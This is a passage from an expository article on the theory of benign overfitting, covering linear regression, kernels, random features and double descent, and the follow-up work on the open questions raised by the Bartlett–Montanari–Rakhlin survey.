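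The second term is the prediction error added by the spiky part. In tail direction $i$, the noise contributes about $\frac1S\sum_j x_{ji}\xi_j$ to the coefficient, where $x_{ji}$ is coordinate $i$ of example $j$. This contribution has variance $n\lambda_i\sigma^2/S^2$. An error in the coefficient adds $\lambda_i$ times its square to the prediction error, and summing over the tail gives the second term. If the tail has $N$ equal eigenvalues, the term is $n/N$, because the noise from $n$ labels is spread over $N$ directions.

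Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler also proved a lower bound of the same form, so the formula is correct up to constant factors. If the cutoff is at least a certain fraction of $n$, the expected excess risk is at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$. The variance is small only if there are far fewer strong directions and far more tail directions than examples, so benign overfitting in this setting requires overparametrization.

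### The tail must be long and weak

Suppose we have $n=1{,}000$ examples, ten eigenvalues equal to 1, and $N$ tail eigenvalues equal to 0.0001. With $N=100{,}000$, the bracket in the variance bound is $10/1{,}000+1{,}000/100{,}000=0.02$, ignoring constants here and below. The model fits every noisy label exactly, but its error on new data increases by only about 2% of the noise variance. With $N=2{,}000$, the bracket is $0.01+0.5=0.51$, so the increase is about half the noise variance, even though there are still about twice as many parameters as examples.

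The tail's contribution to $XX^{\mathsf T}$ explains the difference. If the inputs are Gaussian, the eigenvalues of this contribution lie roughly between 8 and 12 for $N=100{,}000$, so the matrix is close to a multiple of the identity. For $N=2{,}000$, they range from about 0.02 to 0.58. Some combinations of labels are then about 34 times harder to fit than others, and fitting the noise in them takes large coefficients.

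A long tail can still hurt prediction if its eigenvalues are too large. If we keep $N=100{,}000$ but raise the tail eigenvalues to 0.01, the bracket stays at 0.02, because scaling all the tail eigenvalues equally doesn't change it. But the tail sum, which acts as a ridge penalty, rises from 10 to 1,000. Along a strong direction the data contribute $n\lambda_i=1{,}000$, so this penalty multiplies the signal by $1{,}000/(1{,}000+1{,}000)$, or one half.

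| Tail eigenvalues | Tail sum | Variance bracket | Share of signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 of size 0.0001 | 10 | 0.02 | 99% |
| 2,000 of size 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.51 | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 of size 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 50% |

The lost signal is the bias, the part of the excess risk that would remain if we averaged the fit over the noise. The original theorem had only a rough bound for it. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, proved a sharper one:

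$$\mathrm{bias}^2\;\lesssim\;\Bigl(\frac{S}{n}\Bigr)^2\sum_{i\le k}\frac{\theta_i^{*2}}{\lambda_i}+\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}.$$

The first term comes from shrinking the strong coefficients. The second arises because the fit learns essentially nothing about any signal in the tail, so all of that signal becomes error. If the true coefficients lie entirely in the strong directions and their squares add up to 1, the old bound on the squared bias in the first row of the table is about 0.14 and the new one is 0.0001.

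Since the tail already acts as a penalty, the best explicit penalty can be negative. In the third row, adding a ridge penalty of $-500$ to the total squared error would cancel half the tail's effect and keep about two thirds of the signal instead of half. The variance bracket would rise from 0.02 to 0.05, but this is worthwhile when the noise is low. Tsigler and Bartlett prove that a negative penalty can beat a zero penalty for data with a few strong directions and a long flat tail.

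### How special the data must be

These conditions are hard to meet if the covariance is fixed and has infinitely many directions. Suppose the eigenvalues are $\lambda_i=i^{-1.1}$. The sum beyond index $k$ is about $10k^{-0.1}$, so the effective rank is about $10k$. It reaches $bn$ only when $k$ is at least a tenth of $n$, so $k/n$ does not go to zero. If the eigenvalues decay more slowly, like $1/i$, their sum is infinite. Bartlett, Long and colleagues show that, among sequences of the form $i^{-\alpha}\log^{-\beta}(i+1)$, only those with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$ allow benign overfitting.

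It is much easier when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the sample size. The main eigenvalues can then fall exponentially fast, provided every direction also has a little extra variance. This extra variance must total much less than $n$ but can't be exponentially small. The first row of the table is roughly this case, with a total of 10 and $n=1{,}000$.

The 2019 theorem also assumes that the rotated coordinates are independent and that their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Tsigler and Bartlett dropped the independence assumption for their upper bounds but kept the tail condition. Neither theorem applies directly to a neural network in the linear regime, because the network's features are nonlinear functions of the same input. The 2019 paper states this limit of its own results, and only suggests that slowly decaying eigenvalues in a large finite space may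 matter for deep networks too.

The choice of norm also matters. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to fits that minimize an $\ell_p$ norm, for any fixed $p$ above 1, and to inputs that need not be Gaussian. It also shows that for the $\ell_1$ norm, whether benign overfitting occurs can depend strongly on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

### When the inputs have few coordinates

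Kernel methods run linear regression on a very long list of features. When the inputs have few coordinates, standard kernels that fit noisy data perfectly predict poorly, even though so many features might seem enough to absorb the noise. The survey's example is the Laplace kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by $e^{-\|x-x'\|/h}$.

In one dimension, the survey compares the minimum-norm fit to a rope hanging from nails at the data points. For a very large bandwidth $h$, the rope is taut, and the fit joins neighbouring points with straight lines. A prediction a fraction $t$ of the way between two points then weights their noise by $1-t$ and $t$, so its variance is $\sigma^2[(1-t)^2+t^2]$. This variance averages $\tfrac23\sigma^2$ over the gap, however close the points are. For a very small $h$, the fit is a spike at each data point and almost zero elsewhere, so it misses the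 signal.

No intermediate bandwidth fixes the problem. In *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) assumed a smooth $f^*$ that isn't identically zero, random inputs with a density bounded above and below, and noise of $+1$ or $-1$. They proved that in any fixed odd dimension, with probability approaching 1, the excess risk stays above a positive constant for every bandwidth at once, so choosing the bandwidth after seeing the data doesn't help. They restricted the result to odd dimensions for technical convenience and expected it to hold in even dimensions too.

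The proof compares the bandwidth with the typical distance between neighbouring points, which is about $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. If the bandwidth is at least of that order, the fit can't change quickly. It is wrong by 1 at each training input, so it stays wrong over a surrounding region with a volume of about $1/n$, and $n$ such regions add up to a constant error. If the bandwidth is much smaller, the fit falls towards zero between the points and loses a fixed share of the signal.

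Later papers traced the failure to smoothness. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, showed that the same failure occurs with Gaussian and Cauchy kernels in any fixed dimension when the inputs lie on a regular grid. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, showed that kernels similar to the Laplace kernel fail even without an exact fit, provided the training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction and the fitted function's norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum needed to interpolate. But they also showed that a smooth kernel with a narrow spike added can overfit benignly in a fixed dimension. The spike lets the fit reach each noisy label without disturbing the smooth part, much as the singular weights do in kernel smoothing.

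An excess risk that doesn't shrink to zero can still be modest. Since 2022, researchers have used the term "tempered overfitting" for predictions that remain worse than optimal but better than guessing, according to *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025). The straight-line fit above is an example if the signal is strong enough.

When inputs have many coordinates, ordinary kernels can fit noise with less harm to prediction. For a broad class of kernels that depend on the inner product of two inputs, each with $d$ independent coordinates, the survey gives a variance bound of order $\sigma^2(d^{j}/n+n/d^{j+1})$ when $n$ is between about $d^j$ and $d^{j+1}$. The strong directions are polynomials of degree up to $j$, and the higher degrees form the tail. The sum in parentheses is 0.2 for $d=100$ and $n=1{,}000$, and 0.02 for $d=10{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$. As $n$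 grows, the bound rises and falls repeatedly, with a peak near each power of $d$.

### Random features and double descent

The random features model is closer to a neural network. It has two layers, but the first is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the $m$ output coefficients. This makes it a linear regression on $m$ nonlinear features.

The survey simulates this model with $d=100$ input coordinates, $n=400$ examples, a linear target with signal variance 1, and noise variance 0.5. It uses a very small ridge penalty, varies the width $m$, and averages 20 runs. The training error falls as the width grows and is close to zero once $m$ exceeds $n$. The test error peaks at $m=n$, then falls again and soon levels off. This pattern is called double descent because, in its general form, the test error falls, peaks where an exact fit first becomes possible, and then falls again.

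At $m=n$ the feature matrix is square, so there is typically only one exact fit. Some combinations of coefficients barely change the outputs. If a one-unit change in such a combination moves the outputs by only 0.01, fitting a noise error of 1 requires a change of 100. Without any penalty, the theoretical test error at this peak is infinite. With more features, the model can fit the same noise using much smaller coefficients.

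*The generalization error of random features regression* (2019), by Mei and Montanari, derived the exact test error for large $m$, $n$ and $d$ in fixed proportion, and the simulations match it closely. The mechanism resembles the one in linear regression. Each feature is a linear function of the input plus a nonlinear remainder, and the remainders behave almost like independent noise. For the common activation $\max(0,z)$, the remainder accounts for about 27% of a feature's variance. The remainders give the model a long tail, which absorbs label noise and shrinks the signal.

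In this regime the model can learn only the linear part of $f^*$, and the nonlinear part acts as extra noise. With more data, the model can learn more of $f^*$. For example, if $d=100$ and the width is much larger than the sample size, the theory suggests that 1,000 examples are enough for the linear part alone, and 100,000 are enough for quadratic functions too. Making the network much wider than the sample size brings little improvement.

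These results assume that the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere, so they vary equally in every direction, and that the size of the label noise doesn't depend on the input. The exact curves also treat the nonlinear part of the target as a random function. If the inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, its dimension should replace $d$.

Under these assumptions, an exact fit can be the best choice. The signal-to-noise ratio here is the variance of the target's linear part divided by the combined variance of its nonlinear part and the label noise. In the simulation above, it is $1/0.5=2$. The survey states that above a critical ratio, any increase in the ridge penalty raises the limiting test error, so the best penalty is zero. Below that ratio, a positive penalty predicts better. A natural explanation is that the nonlinear remainders already shrink the coefficients. When the signal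 is strong, extra shrinkage removes more signal than noise, but when it is weak, the built-in shrinkage isn't enough.

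## The questions the survey left open and what followed

In the linear regime, a network stays close to a linear approximation throughout training. *Deep learning* ends with five questions about what happens outside this regime. Later work gives partial answers, mostly for networks with one hidden layer.

### Simple and spiky parts in nonlinear networks

In the survey's examples of benign overfitting, the fitted function splits into a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise. Bartlett and colleagues asked whether the functions learned by nonlinear networks split in the same way.

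Part of the answer follows from the definition of benign overfitting. A rule that fits noisy labels exactly differs from the true function at each training input by the noise in that label, so it can predict well on new inputs only if it has spikes of some kind. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) shows that nearly exact fits also need such spikes. It is harder to prove that gradient descent on a nonlinear network finds such a rule.

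Studies of classification often write each neuron's weights as the sum of their starting value, a part along the signal the examples share, and a part along the random noise in individual training inputs. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) uses this signal-noise decomposition for a two-layer convolutional network trained on data in which fewer than half of each class's labels are wrong. When inputs have many coordinates, the noise in one input is nearly perpendicular to the noise in another. The network can therefore memorize one wrong label without much effect on its other predictions, much as the long tail absorbs noise in linear regression.

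*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) gives a condition for when this memorization is harmless. In its setting a weaker model supplies the labels, so the label errors are the weaker model's mistakes. For a fixed mix of examples, the outcome depends on

$$\frac{n\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma_p^4\,d},$$

where $\|\nu\|$ is the length of the signal, $\sigma_p$ the size of the noise in each input coordinate, and $d$ the number of coordinates. Overfitting is benign if this ratio is above one constant and harmful if it is below another. Doubling the length of the signal therefore helps as much as having 16 times as many examples. Both papers assume inputs made of a clean signal plus random noise, and it's unclear how well that describes photographs or text.

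### Which solution nonlinear training selects

In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero converges to the minimum-norm interpolant. The survey left open how nonlinearity changes this. Montanari and Urbani give the most detailed answer so far, following a two-layer network through all of training. In their model, each label is a nonlinear function of the input's projection onto a single direction, plus noise.

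Suppose the network has $m$ neurons and starts from the small output scale of the mean-field limit. It first learns the relevant direction, in a time that doesn't depend on $m$, and training and test error fall together. To fit the noise as well, the output weights must grow from order 1 to order $\sqrt m$, which takes a time of order $m$. The test error hardly changes for most of that time, then rises as the training error goes to zero. The neurons' alignment with the relevant direction also falls to about $1/\sqrt m$, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. The final test error is that of a kernel method, whose features don't depend on the data.

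If the network instead starts with output weights of order $\sqrt m$, it largely skips the useful phase. In one of the paper's examples, the predictable part of the labels has variance 1.4, of which 0.9 is linear, and the noise has variance 0.09. From a mean-field start, according to the theory, the squared test error falls to 0.09, the best possible, before overfitting begins. From the larger start, the network learns only the linear part, so the error never falls below the nonlinear variance plus the noise variance, $0.5+0.09=0.59$.

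So in this model, training reaches the best solution before it fits the data exactly, and overfitting is not benign. This differs from the survey's random features results, where an exact fit can be best if the signal is strong enough.

Most of these conclusions rest on an approximation in which Montanari and Urbani replace each example's fitting error, a random function of the weights, with a Gaussian process that has the same mean and covariance. Their simulations of actual two-layer networks agree well with the resulting curves. They rigorously prove only that the gap between test and training error stays small for times well below $m^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, that is a time of 10 for 10,000 neurons, while the approximate theory predicts that overfitting starts at a time of around 10,000.

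### Fitting noise when inputs have few coordinates

Standard kernel methods that exactly fit noisy data predict poorly when the inputs have few coordinates, however much data there is. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin asked how neural networks could avoid this limitation.

Perhaps their overfitting is often tempered instead, a term Mallinar and colleagues introduced for the middle ground between benign and catastrophic overfitting. As Ranade and Sahai (2026) explain in *The Fourth Quadrant*, the standard example is a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example. With enough data, its error rate is roughly twice the lowest possible. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, for instance, the best rule is wrong 10% of the time and the copying rule about 18%. Other researchers have since shown tempered overfitting for neural networks too.

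But Park and colleagues prove that a network can escape the limit if it starts from the right weights. They build on the kernels of Haas and colleagues, which combine a smooth part with a narrow spike. The network has one hidden layer with the standard ReLU activation, and the inputs are uniform on a sphere of fixed dimension. A small fraction of the neurons start with Gaussian weights and learn the overall shape of the target. Each of the others is initially active only on a tiny cap of the sphere around a random centre. The caps don't depend on the data, but they must shrink as the sample grows.

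With high probability, the caps are too small for any of them to contain two training points. A local neuron then helps to fit at most one label. Let $G$ be the matrix of similarities between training inputs that the Gaussian neurons produce. When the network is very wide, training depends on a matrix proportional to

$$G+rI ,$$

because the local neurons add the same amount to each diagonal entry and nothing elsewhere. This is the form that the long tail produced in linear regression, and it has the same effect. The smooth part of the network approaches ridge regression, with a penalty set by $r$, and the local neurons fit whatever is left of each label.

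For 10,000 training points on a sphere in three dimensions, the paper's choice of cap size gives each cap a radius of about 0.000003 at a confidence level of 95%. The spikes then have a root-mean-square size of at most 0.00065 on new inputs, so they do almost no harm.

A random cap of that size covers a given training point with a probability of about 2.6 in a trillion, so it takes nearly 400 billion local neurons to have one at each training point on average. The training time also grows roughly like $n^3$. The proof keeps the network in the linear regime, so the result depends on unusual starting weights, which no one uses in real networks, and not on feature learning. The theorem does show that exact fits to noise don't always fail in low dimension.

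Ordinary networks might avoid the problem if training stops early. Park and colleagues show that with a fixed kernel, gradient descent needs a time at least proportional to $n$ to fit a fixed share of the noise. If training stops well before then, a network in the linear regime has not fitted most of the noise, so the limit on interpolation doesn't apply to it.

### Whether the simple part grows

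In the survey's kernel results, the simple part includes higher-degree polynomials as the amount of data increases. The fourth question was whether the simple part of a realistic network also grows with the amount of data and the network's size.

The evidence on this is indirect. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reviews measurements of effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in weight space that the data pin down:

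$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}.$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures of the training loss in different directions, and $\alpha$ is a chosen cutoff. If $\alpha=1$ and the curvatures are 100, 1 and 0.01, the three directions contribute about 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, for a total of about 1.5. Maddox and colleagues found in 2020 that, after training, larger networks had a lower effective dimensionality than smaller ones. Goldblum and colleagues found in 2024 that larger language models generate sequences with shorter descriptions. Wilson suggests that flat solutions, which tend to be simpler, take up a growing share of weight space as networks get larger, but treats the explanation as an open question.

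These findings fit the idea that larger networks tend to learn simpler functions, but they don't answer the survey's question because they describe the whole trained function without separating its simple part from its spikes. A network can also become easier to compress as it gets wider and still learn more from additional data.

Montanari and Urbani separate learning from overfitting in time. If the ratio of examples to parameters stays fixed, larger networks start to overfit later, which leaves a longer period in which the network has learned the signal but not the noise. But their target depends on only one direction, so the simple part has nothing more to learn once the network has found that direction. They expect similar behaviour for targets that depend on several directions, but leave that analysis to future work.

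### How much overparametrization training needs

With standard scaling, the survey's guarantee of fast training for a two-layer network requires well over $n^2$ parameters, though about $n$ should be enough to fit $n$ data points. The survey left open how many of these extra parameters gradient methods need outside the linear regime.

Montanari and Urbani's calculations suggest that even a small excess of parameters over examples is enough for training to reach zero error, provided that the output weights are large enough or have time to grow. They train on labels that are pure noise and hold every output weight at $\gamma\sqrt m$. Whenever there are more first-layer weights than examples, they find a sharp threshold for $\gamma$. Training reaches zero error above the threshold and stops at a positive error below it. As the width grows, the threshold approaches a constant between 0 and 1.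 If the output weights can also change, they grow until they are close to the threshold, and the network then fits the noise.

This requirement is much lower than $n^2$, but it comes from the same Gaussian approximation, in the limit of a very large network, and it concerns only fitting. In this model, networks trained until they exactly fit noisy data predict worse than they did earlier in training. Park and colleagues' construction predicts well but needs an extremely large width. The survey's two conjectures, about tractable training and good prediction, may therefore require different amounts of overparametrization.

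### Is the puzzle special to deep learning?

Wilson argues that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparametrization are not unique to neural networks and that older theory can explain them. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that rises with the power of $x$. It fits simple data with a simple curve because the penalty discourages high powers, but it can also fit pure noise exactly.

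Bartlett and colleagues would hardly dispute that other models behave this way, since their own best examples are linear regression and kernel methods. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) likewise describes benign overfitting as known in several classical statistical models. The disagreement is about theory. Wilson relies on bounds that don't penalize the size of the function class. Before seeing the data, we give each rule $f$ in a countable class a weight $P(f)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate of every rule satisfies

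$$L(f)\le\hat L(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(f)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}} .$$

If the weights $P(f)$ favour short descriptions, $\log(1/P(f))$ is roughly the compressed size of the trained network in bits, times $\log 2$. For a network with a million parameters, stored at 32 bits each, that fits 50,000 examples exactly, the bound without compression is about 15, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the network could be compressed to 1,000 bytes, the bound would be about 0.24. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues used bounds of this general type to guarantee an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

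That is good evidence that counting parameters is the wrong way to measure complexity. But the labels in CIFAR-10 are mostly correct, and the survey's main argument against the classical bounds is about noisy labels. Suppose 10% of the labels in a yes-or-no problem are wrong at random, and a rule fits all of them. The rule must contain enough information to reproduce the errors, about 0.47 bits per example on average. The total number of bits grows in proportion to $n$ and cancels the $n$ in the bound's denominator, so the bound stays at about 0.40 however much data we have, while the best possible error rate is 0.10. With 20% of the labels wrong, the bound is 0.50, no better than guessing. So this bound can't explain near-optimal prediction from an exact fit to noise either.

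Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Wilson uses "benign overfitting" to mean the ability to fit noise combined with good predictions on structured data, which the older bounds handle well. The survey uses the term for a rule that predicts well after actually fitting noise. Wilson also discusses a mixed case, in which a residual network and a Gaussian process (a kernel-based method) fit CIFAR-10 exactly with some of the labels altered. Their predictions get steadily worse as more labels are altered, which sounds more like tempered overfitting than benign overfitting.

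Wilson also doubts that the bias of stochastic training is needed for good prediction, which bears on the survey's conjecture about implicit regularization. Geiping and colleagues found in 2021 that gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as the stochastic version. This is consistent with the survey, whose examples mostly use full gradient descent. A 2022 experiment by Chiang and colleagues is more of a challenge. They drew weights at random until they found some with a low training loss, and these networks predicted competitively with ones trained by stochastic gradient descent. Since they used no descent, the bias toward good solutions must come from the parametrization. It's hard to know how far this result extends, because random search is impractical for large networks.

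### Models that never fit their data exactly

The puzzle may also matter less for large language models. Wilson notes that many of them are not overparametrized, so they can't fit their training data exactly.

Overfitting also depends on how many passes training makes through the data. Montanari and Urbani point out that during the first pass, each new example tests the current model on data it has not seen, so training and test error stay close. They add that further passes improve the results in most applications but also bring back overfitting. The survey's questions therefore still matter wherever data are scarce enough to reuse.

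Single-pass training raises another puzzle, because a gradient step that overshoots a training example can give a much lower test error than one that fits it exactly. Ranade and Sahai study linear regression without label noise, where the label is a rescaled copy of one signal coordinate with variance $\gamma$, and the other $d$ coordinates are irrelevant. Take $\gamma=100$, $d=1{,}000$ and a single training example with label 1. A gradient step from zero that fits this example exactly gives a test error of 0.83, only slightly better than the 1.0 from always predicting zero. A step ten times as long gives a test error of 0.09, even though it predicts 10 for the training example, a squared error of 81.

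This happens because the training input consists mostly of irrelevant coordinates. An exact fit gives the signal only 9% of the weight it should have, while the longer step gives it 91%. The longer step also puts more weight on the irrelevant coordinates, but their contributions add up fully only on the training input and mostly cancel on new inputs.

With more examples, the same thing happens when $n$ is well above $d/\gamma^2$ but well below $d/\gamma$, which are 5 and 500 for $\gamma=100$ and $d=50{,}000$. In this range, any linear predictor built from the training inputs that predicts well must fit the training data worse than a predictor that always outputs zero. One pass of stochastic gradient descent with a large step size finds such a predictor. The training inputs in this model are artificially regular, but Ranade and Sahai report that the effect, which they call benign misfitting,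 persists with Gaussian data. High training error doesn't imply poor prediction here, just as low training error doesn't in the survey's examples.

### How researchers use the survey

The publisher's page for the survey showed 53 citations on 27 April 2024. Publishers' counts usually depend on the reference lists that other publishers register, so they miss many preprints and theses. Google Scholar includes more of these, so its counts tend to be higher. In June 2024, nearly three years after publication, the survey was third on Cambridge University Press's *Most read* list for *Acta Numerica*, which ranks articles by views and downloads over the previous 90 days.

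Park and colleagues cite the survey as a reference on benign overfitting, as the source of the idea that a predictor can combine a simple estimate with narrow spikes, and as a precedent for fixing the output signs of a two-layer network and training only the first layer.
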